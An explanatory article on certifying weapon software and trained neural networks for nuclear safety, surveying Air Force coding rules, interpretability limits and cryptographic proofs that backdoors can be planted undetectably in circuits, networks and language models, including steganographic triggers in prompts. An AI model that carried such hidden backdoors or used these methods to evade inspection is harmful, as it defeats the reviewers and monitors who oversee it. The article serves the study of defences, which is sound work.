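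Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out the Air Force's claim that software which has passed NSCCA cannot contribute to a breach of nuclear safety. A complete proof about one program could justify that claim for the breaches that engineers had defined in advance, if the processor worked as they had described it. For example, a proof that the program never launches without authorization would not show that it always obeys a Safing Command.

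Automatic tools can search for proofs, but they run into a finite version of the same difficulty. Theorists often represent a program with a fixed-size input as a *circuit*, a network of simple logical operations such as AND and NOT. Deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is called the *satisfiability problem*. If a circuit output 1 whenever the weapon launched without authorization, an inspector would have to solve this problem to rule out such a launch. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every circuit, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Modern tools can handle many large circuits that engineers designed for ordinary purposes, but a saboteur can deliberately write code that the tools can't handle.

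### What obfuscation can hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but people cannot tell how it works. Programmers have informal ways of doing this, such as scrambling names and adding pointless steps. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues printed one example, a contest-winning Morse code translator that looks like random punctuation, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001). They wanted to know whether anyone could obfuscate code with a mathematical guarantee.

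The strongest guarantee considered for obfuscated code is the *virtual black box*, which means that anything someone can efficiently work out from the code, they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. Inspectors would then learn no more from reading the code than from testing it, and testers can't tell a program with one randomly chosen trigger from a program with none.

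Barak and colleagues proved that no method can give this guarantee for every program. The idea behind the proof uses two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply:

- The *lock* takes a message. It returns the reply if the message is the password, and zero otherwise.
- The *tester* takes another program as its input, runs that program on the password, and returns 1 if it gets the secret reply.

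Someone who can only run these programs has to guess the password and will almost certainly get nothing but zeros, so they can't tell the lock from a dud that always returns zero. Someone who has the code of the lock and the tester, however badly scrambled, can feed the lock's code to the tester, which returns 1 for a real lock and 0 for a dud. So even scrambled code reveals something that running the programs does not.

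The full proof merges the two programs into one and has to work around the fact that a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed size and can't take in its own description. The result holds even if the person obfuscating has unlimited computing time and wants to hide only one bit of information.

The proof by Barak and colleagues gives inspectors little reassurance, because it shows only that some programs must leak some information, and the programs it uses are contrived, as they acknowledge. A saboteur needs to hide one particular thing and can choose which program to hide it in.

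The paper also defined a weaker guarantee, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. It applies to two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that doubles a number and one that adds the number to itself. After one of them is obfuscated, no efficient method should be able to tell which it was with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The guarantee does not cover two programs whose outputs differ on even one input.

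A simple method achieves this if computing time doesn't matter. It replaces each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that does the same thing, so both originals become the same text. The search would take far too long for any useful program, so the question was whether an efficient method existed.

Although its guarantee is weaker, indistinguishability obfuscation hides anything that any other efficient method could have hidden, provided the program is first padded to the size of that method's output. If another method hides a fact about a program, applying indistinguishability obfuscation to the result keeps the fact hidden, because an observer could have done that step too. Applying it instead to the original program, padded with idle instructions, must give a result that looks no different, because the two inputs are the same size and do the same thing. The fact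 is therefore hidden in that case too.

Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first general construction in 2013. It and its successors relied on new mathematical assumptions, several of which other researchers broke, according to *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020). Jain and colleagues based their own construction on four problems that mathematicians had already studied for other purposes. Two involve recovering a secret from linear equations that contain errors. The third is to distinguish the output of a very simple random-number generator from true randomness, and the fourth concerns mathematical groups that some encryption schemes already use.

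Jain and colleagues proved that if all four problems are hard enough, indistinguishability obfuscation exists for every circuit whose size doesn't grow too fast as the task gets larger. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, but nearly all modern cryptography also relies on unproven assumptions of this kind. A large quantum computer could solve the one about groups, so the construction might not stay secure for as long as a missile stays in service.

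### A backdoor that inspectors cannot find

Indistinguishability obfuscation, combined with a *pseudorandom generator*, is enough to hide a backdoor. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues prove this for circuits, then apply it to neural networks, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). A pseudorandom generator is a function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one, here twice as long. G is secure if no efficient method can distinguish its output from a truly random string of the same length, even though everyone knows how G works.

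A 128-bit seed gives a 256-bit output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds and 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit strings, so G can produce at most one in 2¹²⁸ of those strings, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Now take a program that normally behaves properly but misbehaves if part of its input, x, satisfies G(x) = b, where b is a fixed 256-bit number in the code. Everything depends on how the programmer chose b:

| Program | How the programmer made it | Trigger |
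|---|---|---|
| Clean | No hidden branch, only idle instructions to make it the same size | None |
| Dud | Hidden branch, with b chosen at random | Almost certainly none |
| Sabotaged | Hidden branch, with b = G(s) for a secret random seed s | s |

If b is random, there is almost certainly no x for which G(x) = b, so the dud's hidden branch can never run and the dud behaves exactly like the clean program. If b = G(s), anyone who knows s can trigger the backdoor by sending s.

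Suppose the programmer obfuscates all three. The proof that an inspector can't tell the clean program from the sabotaged one has two steps:

1. The clean program and the dud have the same size and behave identically, except in the one case in 3.4 × 10³⁸ where a random b happens to have a matching seed. By the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient inspector can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
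2. The dud and the sabotaged program differ only in b. Suppose an inspector could distinguish their obfuscated versions. Anyone could then use that inspector to break G. They would take a string of unknown origin, insert it as b, obfuscate the program and ask for a verdict. The verdict would reveal whether the string came from G, which contradicts the assumption that G is secure.

An inspector therefore can do only negligibly better than guessing when telling the clean program from the dud, or the dud from the sabotaged program. These two small advantages add up to one that is still negligible, so the inspector can't reliably tell the clean program from the sabotaged one either. For example, an inspector who wrongly rejected 1 percent of obfuscated clean programs would reject almost exactly 1 percent of the sabotaged ones.

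This result is a much bigger problem for inspectors than Rice's theorem, which shows only that every checker fails on some program, possibly one that nobody would ever write. Here a saboteur can produce as many programs as they like, each from a new random seed, and every efficient inspector will do little better than guess on nearly all of them.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a simpler construction, which hides the malicious branch behind a satisfiability problem, would not be enough. The solution to the problem, if there is one, would be the trigger. Satisfiability seems to be hard in the sense that no fast method solves every case, but any particular solvable problem can be solved quickly by a method that already contains the solution. The saboteur needs problems that are hard when drawn at random. A secure generator provides them, but nobody has shown that satisfiability problems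 drawn at random are hard.

With G alone, anyone who intercepts one malicious message learns s and can reuse it. The paper therefore also requires x to come with a digital signature on the rest of the input. Someone who sees one working message then can't make another for a different input, so a defender who captured one malicious command to a weapon couldn't use it to create others.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their proof describes how difficulty grows as programs and secret keys get larger, so it doesn't directly show how large or slow an obfuscated weapon program would be. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation require far too much computation for ordinary software, but a certifier would be unwise to rely on that remaining true for decades.

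### Refusing code that nobody can read

The proof compares an obfuscated clean program with an obfuscated sabotaged one. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers also obfuscate their products, and give reasons why a company might, such as protecting trade secrets or private data. If honest developers hand over readable code, obfuscated code stands out. The inspector still can't tell whether it contains a backdoor, but can refuse it anyway.

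The Air Force already requires intelligible source code for weapon software, and as the customer it can insist on this, unlike someone buying an office program. A rule against unreadable code rejects some harmless programs, as the cautious launch checker does. The theorem limits only an inspector who has to accept obfuscated code or prove sabotage before rejecting a program.

Without obfuscation, a reviewer would see that the hidden branch has a test that compares G(x) with a fixed number and leads to a launch if passed. The reviewer can't work out whether any x passes the test, but doesn't need to. If none does, the branch is unused code, which the Air Force prohibits, and if one does, it is a backdoor. Either way, the developer has to remove it unless there is a legitimate reason for the comparison.

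Developers sometimes have such a reason. Computers commonly check a password by scrambling what the user types and comparing the result with a stored value, so that someone who reads the stored value doesn't learn the password. Suppose a developer used this method for an authorization code and added a second stored value, described as an empty slot for future use that had been filled with random digits. Even if the source code were perfectly clear, a reader couldn't tell whether the digits were random or whether somebody knew a code that matched them.

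A reviewer could require the developer to delete the slot. If the program needs the value, someone independent of the developer should generate it, or the developer should derive it from a public text by a published procedure, so that others can repeat the calculation. Reviewers therefore need to read a program's instructions and also ask where its unexplained numbers came from.

A developer might have a good reason to obfuscate the final program, for example to make a captured weapon harder to study. Reviewers could accept this if they received the readable original, the obfuscating tool and the tool's random choices. They could then inspect the original, repeat the obfuscation and compare the result bit for bit with the delivered file. They would also have to check that the tool met the standard definition of obfuscation, which requires the obfuscated program to give the same outputs as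 the original for every random choice. A developer then couldn't plant a backdoor by picking particular random numbers. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the reviewers see the program before obfuscation.

The right to refuse has gaps. The Air Force doesn't require a full source review for compilers or for some commercial operating systems. The rule on intelligible code doesn't stop programs that only look clear, like Åkesson's entry in the warhead contest. A saboteur who can get two mismatched definitions past the reviewers has little need for advanced cryptography.

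Refusing to certify unreadable code is a reasonable policy only if the developer can supply a readable version. A programmer who submits scrambled code still has the original, but the builder of a trained neural network usually has no readable version, so certifiers who applied the rule strictly would have to do without the network.

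## The software review rules applied to a trained network

Refusing unreadable code is a simple policy for ordinary software, but a trained network can meet only some of the Air Force's rules. If the network is *frozen*, meaning that nobody changes its weights after training, it can meet several of them about as easily as any other program. It cannot meet the rules that rely on a program having separate parts, each with a job that a reviewer can check.

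### Whether the rules cover networks

The 2022 text never mentions machine learning. But the Department of the Air Force counts data files as software, along with "external parameters" that affect a weapon's operation. Weights are such parameters, so the rules would cover a weights file as well as the program that does the arithmetic. It is less clear whether the rules cover training data, because they never go into the weapon. Like build scripts, training data could escape review even though they determine the weights.

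Some networks could enter nuclear operations without meeting the coding rules, because those rules apply only to software that undergoes NSCCA or NSATE. Aircraft mission planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator supplies human intent by entering the targeting data. A network that suggested targeting data to the operator would also be exempt, even if operators rarely questioned its suggestions. Similarly, a network that matched camera images to a map for navigation might not need an NSATE if the weapon also had an independent inertial system.

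The Air Force may already have changed these rules. In June 2025 more than 80 experts met for three days to rewrite the manual. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* lists "emerging technology" among the reasons for the update but does not mention artificial intelligence. The only public detail of the draft is in a photo caption by Catanach, which refers to proposed changes to section 4.3.1.2. The 2022 text has no section with that number, so the drafters had probably expanded or reordered the chapter on verification. The Air Force planned to publish the new manual in 2025, but its publications site still carried the 2022 text in July 2026. An edition issued since then could contain rules for learned components, though nothing in the announcements suggests that it does.

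The Pentagon has new rules for a different use of AI, writing software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models and significant datasets they used. Code that an AI system writes in C fits the existing weapon rules fairly well, since reviewers can read it as they would read a programmer's.

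### The rules one at a time

"Small" here means a network with a few thousand weights that does one narrow job, and "large" means one with billions.

| Rule | Small frozen network | Large frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Ada, C or C++ | Yes | Possible, but unusual |
| Does not modify itself | Yes | Yes |
| No random execution in software that cancels signals or makes the weapon safe | Yes, on a simple processor | Difficult on the usual hardware |
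| Intelligible source | Only with a handful of weights | No |
| Each requirement traced to a unit of code | Only to the whole network | Only to the whole network |
| Single-purpose components for Critical Signals | By intention, which reviewers cannot confirm by reading | No, if the network does many jobs |
| Protected bit patterns for internal commands | No | No |
| No unused code | Passes, but the test proves nothing | Passes, but the test proves nothing |

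The language rule is easy to meet because the program that runs a network is so short. This C code computes one layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++) {
    float sum = bias[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 64; j++)
        sum += weight[i][j] * input[j];
    output[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

A reviewer can check these lines in a few minutes, but the behaviour comes from 2,048 weights and 32 added constants, which a developer can store as a table in read-only memory. The Air Force already requires constants to be read-only, so a frozen network cannot change itself. A network that kept learning in service would break the ban on self-modification if certifiers treated its weights as software.

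The ban on random execution applies to software that must cancel a Critical Signal or issue a Safing Command. The code above does the same 2,048 multiplications for every input, so its timing is more predictable than that of many ordinary programs. Training involves a lot of randomness, but that happens before anyone installs the network. Language models normally choose each word partly by chance, but developers can switch this off.

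Hardware causes more trouble for large networks. The Air Force's ban also covers assigning work to processor cores while the program runs. Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which split each sum among thousands of cores that may finish in a different order each time. Because computers round their results, the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference that small can still change a close decision. The Air Force also bars general-purpose computers from components that affect Critical Signals, which excludes the servers that run most large models.

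### Rules that need readable parts

The rule on intelligible source covers code that a tool generated. Training resembles such a tool, except that its output is a table of numbers. A description of the training data and procedure can't substitute for that output, just as an engineer's diagram can't substitute for generated code. The ban on storing the Prearm pattern in usable form is also harder to check in a network. Reviewers can search source code for a string of bits, but a network may reproduce a string it memorized in training even though the string appears nowhere in its weights file.

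If a developer downloaded a trained network and adapted it, the rule that open-source software needs a full source review would apply. Nobody knows how to review billions of published weights to the standard that certification requires. Adapting the network also tends to change nearly every weight, so reviewers could not focus on what changed, as they do with an ordinary software update.

Developers must trace each safety requirement to the lowest unit of software, typically a single function. Reviewers can then use these records to find and question any function that serves no requirement. For a trained network, a developer could complete the records by assigning every requirement to the whole network, but reviewers could not learn from them what any part of the network was for.

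The rule requiring single-purpose components is similarly hard to apply to a trained network. A developer can train a network for one job, but reviewers would still have to establish that it had learned nothing else. The rule covers only the lowest-level Critical Signal routines, so designers can comply by writing those routines in ordinary code.

Networks of any size also fail the rules on internal commands. Weapon software must represent commands and states as patterns of bits that differ enough that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid pattern into another. Inside a network, almost any pattern of bits is a valid number. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the next layer will multiply that by its weights like any other value. The error-correcting memory that the Air Force requires would catch most accidental flips, but the network has no equivalent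 of an invalid command.

None of this necessarily prevents certification, because a program office that cannot meet a requirement can seek a *deviation*, an approved exception. But even with a deviation from the coding rules, the NSCCA team's main task would still be to verify that the system performs only authorized functions, and it would have to do so without the code structure that normally makes this feasible.

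### Why there is no dead branch to cut out

One test input runs every line of the layer above and uses every weight in it, so statement coverage is complete after a single test whether or not someone has planted a backdoor. In ordinary code, developers can delete a malicious block that coverage testing exposes, and the rest of the program will work as before.

Here is an invented example of how a network can store such a behaviour instead. One unit decides whether a camera image shows a landmark, a bridge over a river. It takes these inputs:

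- river: 1 if an earlier layer detected a river, otherwise 0
- bridge: 1 if an earlier layer detected a bridge, otherwise 0
- 10,000 pixels: each +1 if bright and −1 if dark, multiplied by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001

The unit adds up all the contributions and reports the landmark if the total is above 1.5. If the pixels are random, their contributions nearly cancel out, typically summing to within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. The unit then reports the landmark when it gets both river and bridge, and almost never when it gets only one.

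Suppose someone prepares an image with 5,751 pixels that match the signs of their weights. The pixels contribute 0.001 × (5,751 − 4,249) = 1.502, and the unit signals a landmark even with no river and no bridge. A random image would match about 5,000 signs, give or take 50, and its chance of matching 5,751 is less than one in 10⁵⁰.

No single weight in this unit is the backdoor. Each pixel adds at most 0.001, so removing any one weight barely hinders an attacker who can match a few more pixels. Removing all 10,000 would remove the backdoor here, but in a trained network the same weights would normally also help to recognize real landmarks. Reviewers who looked for units that stay inactive throughout their tests, the closest equivalent to looking for unused code, would miss this one because it responds to every genuine landmark.

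It is also unclear whether finding the pattern would prove sabotage. An honestly trained unit can end up with thousands of small leftover weights, and an image that matched their signs would fool it in the same way. Reviewers therefore could not assume that somebody put the pattern there, as they can with a suspicious line of ordinary code.

For a single unit, a reviewer can find the worst case by adding up the sizes of the pixel weights. The total is 10, far above 1.5, so the reviewer could reject the unit without finding the trigger. Across many layers, such sums overestimate the worst case so much that harmless networks fail too. Automatic provers can do better on small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. Their proofs covered every input in a specified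 range, and some took hours. Such proofs are a substitute for readable source code when the network is small and engineers can state exactly what it must never do.

### How much of a network people can read

*Interpretability* research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, has succeeded completely or almost completely only on very small ones. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that the network converted the numbers into waves and combined them. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a tester could have checked every answer in moments without understanding the method.

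A common technique for large networks is to train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on the numbers that pass through one layer. It represents those numbers as combinations of *features*, patterns that people can often name by looking at the inputs that activate them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their autoencoders, with up to 34 million features, accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the numbers at one point in the middle of the network.

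Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, measured the gap more practically in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. When they replaced the numbers inside GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction therefore left out a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

Other researchers trace the steps a model takes from a particular question to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These figures are one to two years old and come from models that their makers have since replaced,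 so newer methods may account for more.

A higher percentage would not necessarily help a certifier, because researchers measure it on ordinary inputs, where a backdoor has little or no effect. A description could account for 99.9 percent of a network's activity on such inputs and still leave out the backdoor, since a saboteur would choose a trigger that never appears in the researchers' data. Templeton and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. The model they studied could list all of London's boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them, and concepts that were rarer in the training data were less likely to have a feature.

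Interpretability could still give reviewers a reason to reject a network, for example if they found a feature that responded to a secret phrase and influenced the output. Failing to find one would be weak evidence that the network had not been sabotaged.

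## Backdoors in networks that are provably undetectable

Better interpretability tools would help reviewers find some backdoors, but probably not all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain networks so that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones, even if it can inspect every weight. The proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve.

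In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network does well on the bank's test cases. But the company can tell any customer how to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. A program office that bought a trained component for a weapon would be in much the same position as the bank.

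### A game between a tester and an attacker

The definition of undetectability starts from an honest training procedure, which takes examples and returns a network. The attacker uses a different procedure, which returns a network and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input, change it slightly and reverse the network's answer. This is more useful to a saboteur than a single secret trigger. If the network detected landmarks in camera images, a saboteur could doctor almost any image so that the network reported a landmark that wasn't there.

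The definition amounts to a game:

1. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads the referee trains a network honestly, and on tails the referee uses the attacker's procedure.
2. The tester examines the network by any efficient method.
3. The tester says whether the network is clean or backdoored.

A tester who guesses blindly is right half the time. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient tester does more than negligibly better than that. "Efficient" and "negligibly" are both defined using a number n, roughly the size of the secret, which the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to find. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. For example, an advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

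The game has a black-box version, in which the tester can only run the network, and a white-box version, in which the tester also gets its complete description. In both, the backdoored network has to be about as accurate as the clean one, because otherwise the tester could win by measuring accuracy. But the backdoored network only has to resemble networks from one particular honest procedure, so one that would look bizarre beside most others still counts as undetectable if that procedure produces equally bizarre networks. Undetectability therefore depends heavily on which procedure the theorist calls honest.

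### A backdoor that works in any network

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simple version, in which the original network takes images of a million pixels, each either bright or dark. The attacker divides the pixels into 128 groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The attacker then adds a small network that checks whether the number of bright pixels in each group matches its assignment. If all 128 groups match, the added network overrides the original and outputs the answer encoded by one chosen pixel. Otherwise the original network answers as usual.

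A given image has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching a randomly chosen pattern, but the attacker can make any image match by flipping at most one pixel in each group. Including the pixel that carries the answer, the attacker changes at most 129 pixels in a million.

A reviewer could find the pattern by reading the weights, and an outsider could work it out from enough doctored images. The full construction therefore replaces the pattern with a digital signature. The network contains only the attacker's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The network checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and if it is, outputs the answer specified in the signed part.

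This works for every training procedure, as long as there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nearly all modern cryptography assumes. Without the private key, no efficient tester, even one who can read all the weights, can find a single input on which the backdoored network differs from the original, because that would mean forging a signature. Seeing many doctored inputs also does not help anyone make a new one, a property called *non-replicability*.

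Testers therefore cannot find such a backdoor by running the network, whatever inputs they choose. A reviewer with the network's weights might still notice the check, as a reader of source code would. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a network with only four layers can check certain signatures. They expected the result to look fairly natural, but could not prove that a reviewer with the weights would miss the backdoor.

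### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

To get past white-box testers, the attacker tampers with nothing except the random numbers used in training. The main construction applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single middle layer, which the procedure fills with random weights from the bell-shaped normal distribution and never adjusts. Each unit in the layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results along with a random offset, and uses a cosine to turn the total into a number between −1 and 1. Training sets only the weights that combine these numbers into a final score. The answer is yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative:

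> score(x) = w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here x is the input, and each unit has random weights g, an offset b and a trained weight w. The product g·x is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its weight in g.

Adding a whole number to the total inside a cosine's brackets makes no difference, because the cosine repeats. Adding a whole number plus a half reverses its sign. The attacker picks a secret key k, which is a list of numbers as long as the input, and draws the random weights so that g·k is almost exactly a whole number plus a half for every unit. Adding the key to an input then reverses every cosine at once. In this invented example with three units, the score goes from 0.39 to −0.39:

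| Unit | Trained weight | Total before | Cosine before | The key adds | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The trick works for any trained weights, so the attacker can follow the prescribed training method on the buyer's own data. It may fail only for inputs whose score is already very close to zero.

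The tester gets the weights, the training data and the random numbers, and may know exactly how the attack works, but lacks the key, which is enough to hide the backdoor. Each unit's random weights can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Without a backdoor, these points form a round cloud. With one, the cloud has almost the same shape but is sliced into thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call *Gaussian pancakes*. If the key changes 100 inputs, the layers are only about a twentieth of the cloud's standard deviation apart.

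The points' positions along exactly the right direction are bunched at regular intervals. Measuring along a direction two degrees off blurs the bunches into a smooth bell curve. A tester who knew which 100 inputs the key changes and tried directions one at a time would still need more than 10¹⁴⁰ of them to be sure of getting within two degrees of the right one. Some existing backdoor detectors look for a direction in which the cloud is unusually wide, but that doesn't work here because the slicing barely changes the width.

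### Why a successful tester would break cryptography

There are cleverer methods than trying every direction, so the proof has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. It does this by showing that anyone with a successful tester could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Suppose someone has a batch of random weights and wants to know whether they form a smooth cloud or a sliced one:

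1. They put the weights into the middle layer of a network.
2. They train the final layer in the normal way.
3. They give the network to the tester. "Clean" means that the cloud was smooth, and "backdoored" means that it was sliced.

Joan Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that detecting the slices is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of a lattice, and another is to find a set of short steps that lead in independent directions. Both are easy to solve by hand in two dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that, in many dimensions, at least one of them cannot be solved efficiently, even approximately and with a quantum computer. New encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers rest on similar assumptions, so the attacker has a firmer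 foundation than general-purpose obfuscation would provide.

The attacker can make the key change very few inputs, but this weakens the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. If a network has a million inputs and the key changes 100 of them, the proof relies on a lattice problem with about 100 dimensions, not a million. Working lattice-based encryption uses several hundred or more, so a careful attacker would make the key change more inputs. The key also changes each affected input by about 2 on average, regardless of the input's scale. A change of that size might go unnoticed in a reading that runs into the thousands, but not in one that stays between 0 and 1.

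The attacker also takes a risk by using the backdoor. Subtracting the original input from the doctored one gives the key, so anyone who obtained one such pair could trigger the backdoor on any input. An investigator could also use the key to prove sabotage, because honestly chosen weights would almost never line up with it in every unit.

A second white-box construction covers networks with one layer of random weights and a simpler kind of unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if positive and zero otherwise. The attacker gives the random weights slightly more spread in one secret direction, so an input that points in that direction produces larger outputs. The proof relies on the difficulty of a different problem, finding a group of nodes that someone has secretly connected to one another in a large random graph.

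### Certificates of robustness

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Honestly trained networks have them too, as in the earlier example where a unit responded to leftover pixel weights as if they were a bridge. Engineers have therefore tried to train networks to resist such changes, and to certify that no small change to an input can alter the answer.

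Undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying that a network is robust to adversarial examples. Suppose a training procedure produced networks with no adversarial examples. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that procedure could produce networks that have an adversarial example close to nearly every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that never approved a fragile network would have to reject the attacker's networks, and because it couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would also have to reject almost all the robust ones.

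The result holds for any training procedure if certifiers can only run the network, because the signature construction works with any procedure. If certifiers have the weights, it holds only for procedures for which someone has found a white-box backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their white-box backdoor works even if engineers train the final layer by a method designed to give certified robustness.

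The argument also applies only to efficient certifiers. The provers that checked the small collision-avoidance networks are not efficient in this sense, because they can take impractically long on large networks. When they finish, their proof covers every input in a given range, including any doctored ones.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In 2022, it was still an open question whether a white-box backdoor could also be non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues considered using obfuscation, but thought indistinguishability obfuscation gave too weak a guarantee to make such a backdoor undetectable in networks from natural training procedures.

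Kalavasis and colleagues got around this by changing the honest procedure. In their version, an honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. An attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. The trigger goes in the least significant digits of the inputs, where changes are hard to notice. The hidden branch is the one that compares G(x) with a fixed number b, and requiring a signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. The conversions round some numbers, so the final network only approximates the original.

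| | Which training procedures | Tester's access | Can outsiders copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Running the network only | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random features only | Weights, data and random numbers | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, followed by obfuscation | Weights | No |

They also extended the idea to language models. Text has no least significant digits, so the attacker hides the trigger by *steganography*, concealing one message inside another. The prompt reads normally, but its wording encodes the secret seed and the signature. When both are correct, the backdoored model answers as a malicious model of the attacker's choice would. This result assumes that the attacker has a suitable way to conceal messages in text.

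Draguns and colleagues worked on language models in 2024 without relying on that kind of pipeline. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they built the secret check directly into the model's weights instead of teaching it to the model through examples. Writing a check into the weights can keep the trigger secret even from someone who reads them, as the signature construction shows, but the check itself may still be detectable. If the attacker had started from a published model, for example, a reviewer could compare the two sets of weights and see what had changed.

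### Watching the inputs instead of the network

A certifier has to judge a network before anyone uses it. Someone who monitors the network in service has an easier job in one respect, because they see the actual input that may contain the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied which kinds of function this defender can protect. Their game is different from the certifier's:

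1. The attacker chooses a clean function from an agreed class, and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but agree with the clean function on all but a tiny fraction of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

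The order matters. Suppose each function outputs yes on exactly one input. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger would choose a clean one that outputs yes on the trigger and a backdoored one that outputs yes on some other input. In either case, the defender would see a function and an input on which it almost certainly outputs no, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

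With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function. The defender takes a sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and trains a new function on them. The backdoor affects so few inputs that the sample will probably contain none of them. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question, and flags that input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

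How well this works depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. Suppose it is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one ordinary input in a billion. Each sample can then contain about 200 million inputs, and the proof by Christiano and colleagues implies that the defender's chance of error is at most about 1 in 67,000. If the backdoor affected as many as one input in 1,000, the defender could do little better than guess.

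The general method takes far too long to run in practice. For a defender with limited time, the answer depends on the class:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples | Yes, if the trigger is rare enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with every input equally likely | Yes, by running the tree once |
| All circuits of moderate size | No, if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

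A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. A backdoored tree needs many tests to behave differently on very few inputs. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the trigger must go through at least 30 tests in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. In a clean tree with 1,000 branch ends, a random input has less than one chance in a million of going through that many. A defender who sees an input go through 30 tests can therefore be fairly sure that it is a trigger, without knowing what the backdoor does.

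For circuits, the attacker uses a scrambling function whose secret key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key works everywhere else but reveals nothing about the correct answer at that input. The attacker punctures the key at the trigger, inserts a wrong answer, and obfuscates the resulting circuit. The defender has the trigger and the circuit's answer but cannot work out whether the answer is wrong. A neural network can compute anything that a circuit of similar size can, so the result rules out a defence that works for every kind of network, though defences for particular kinds could still exist.

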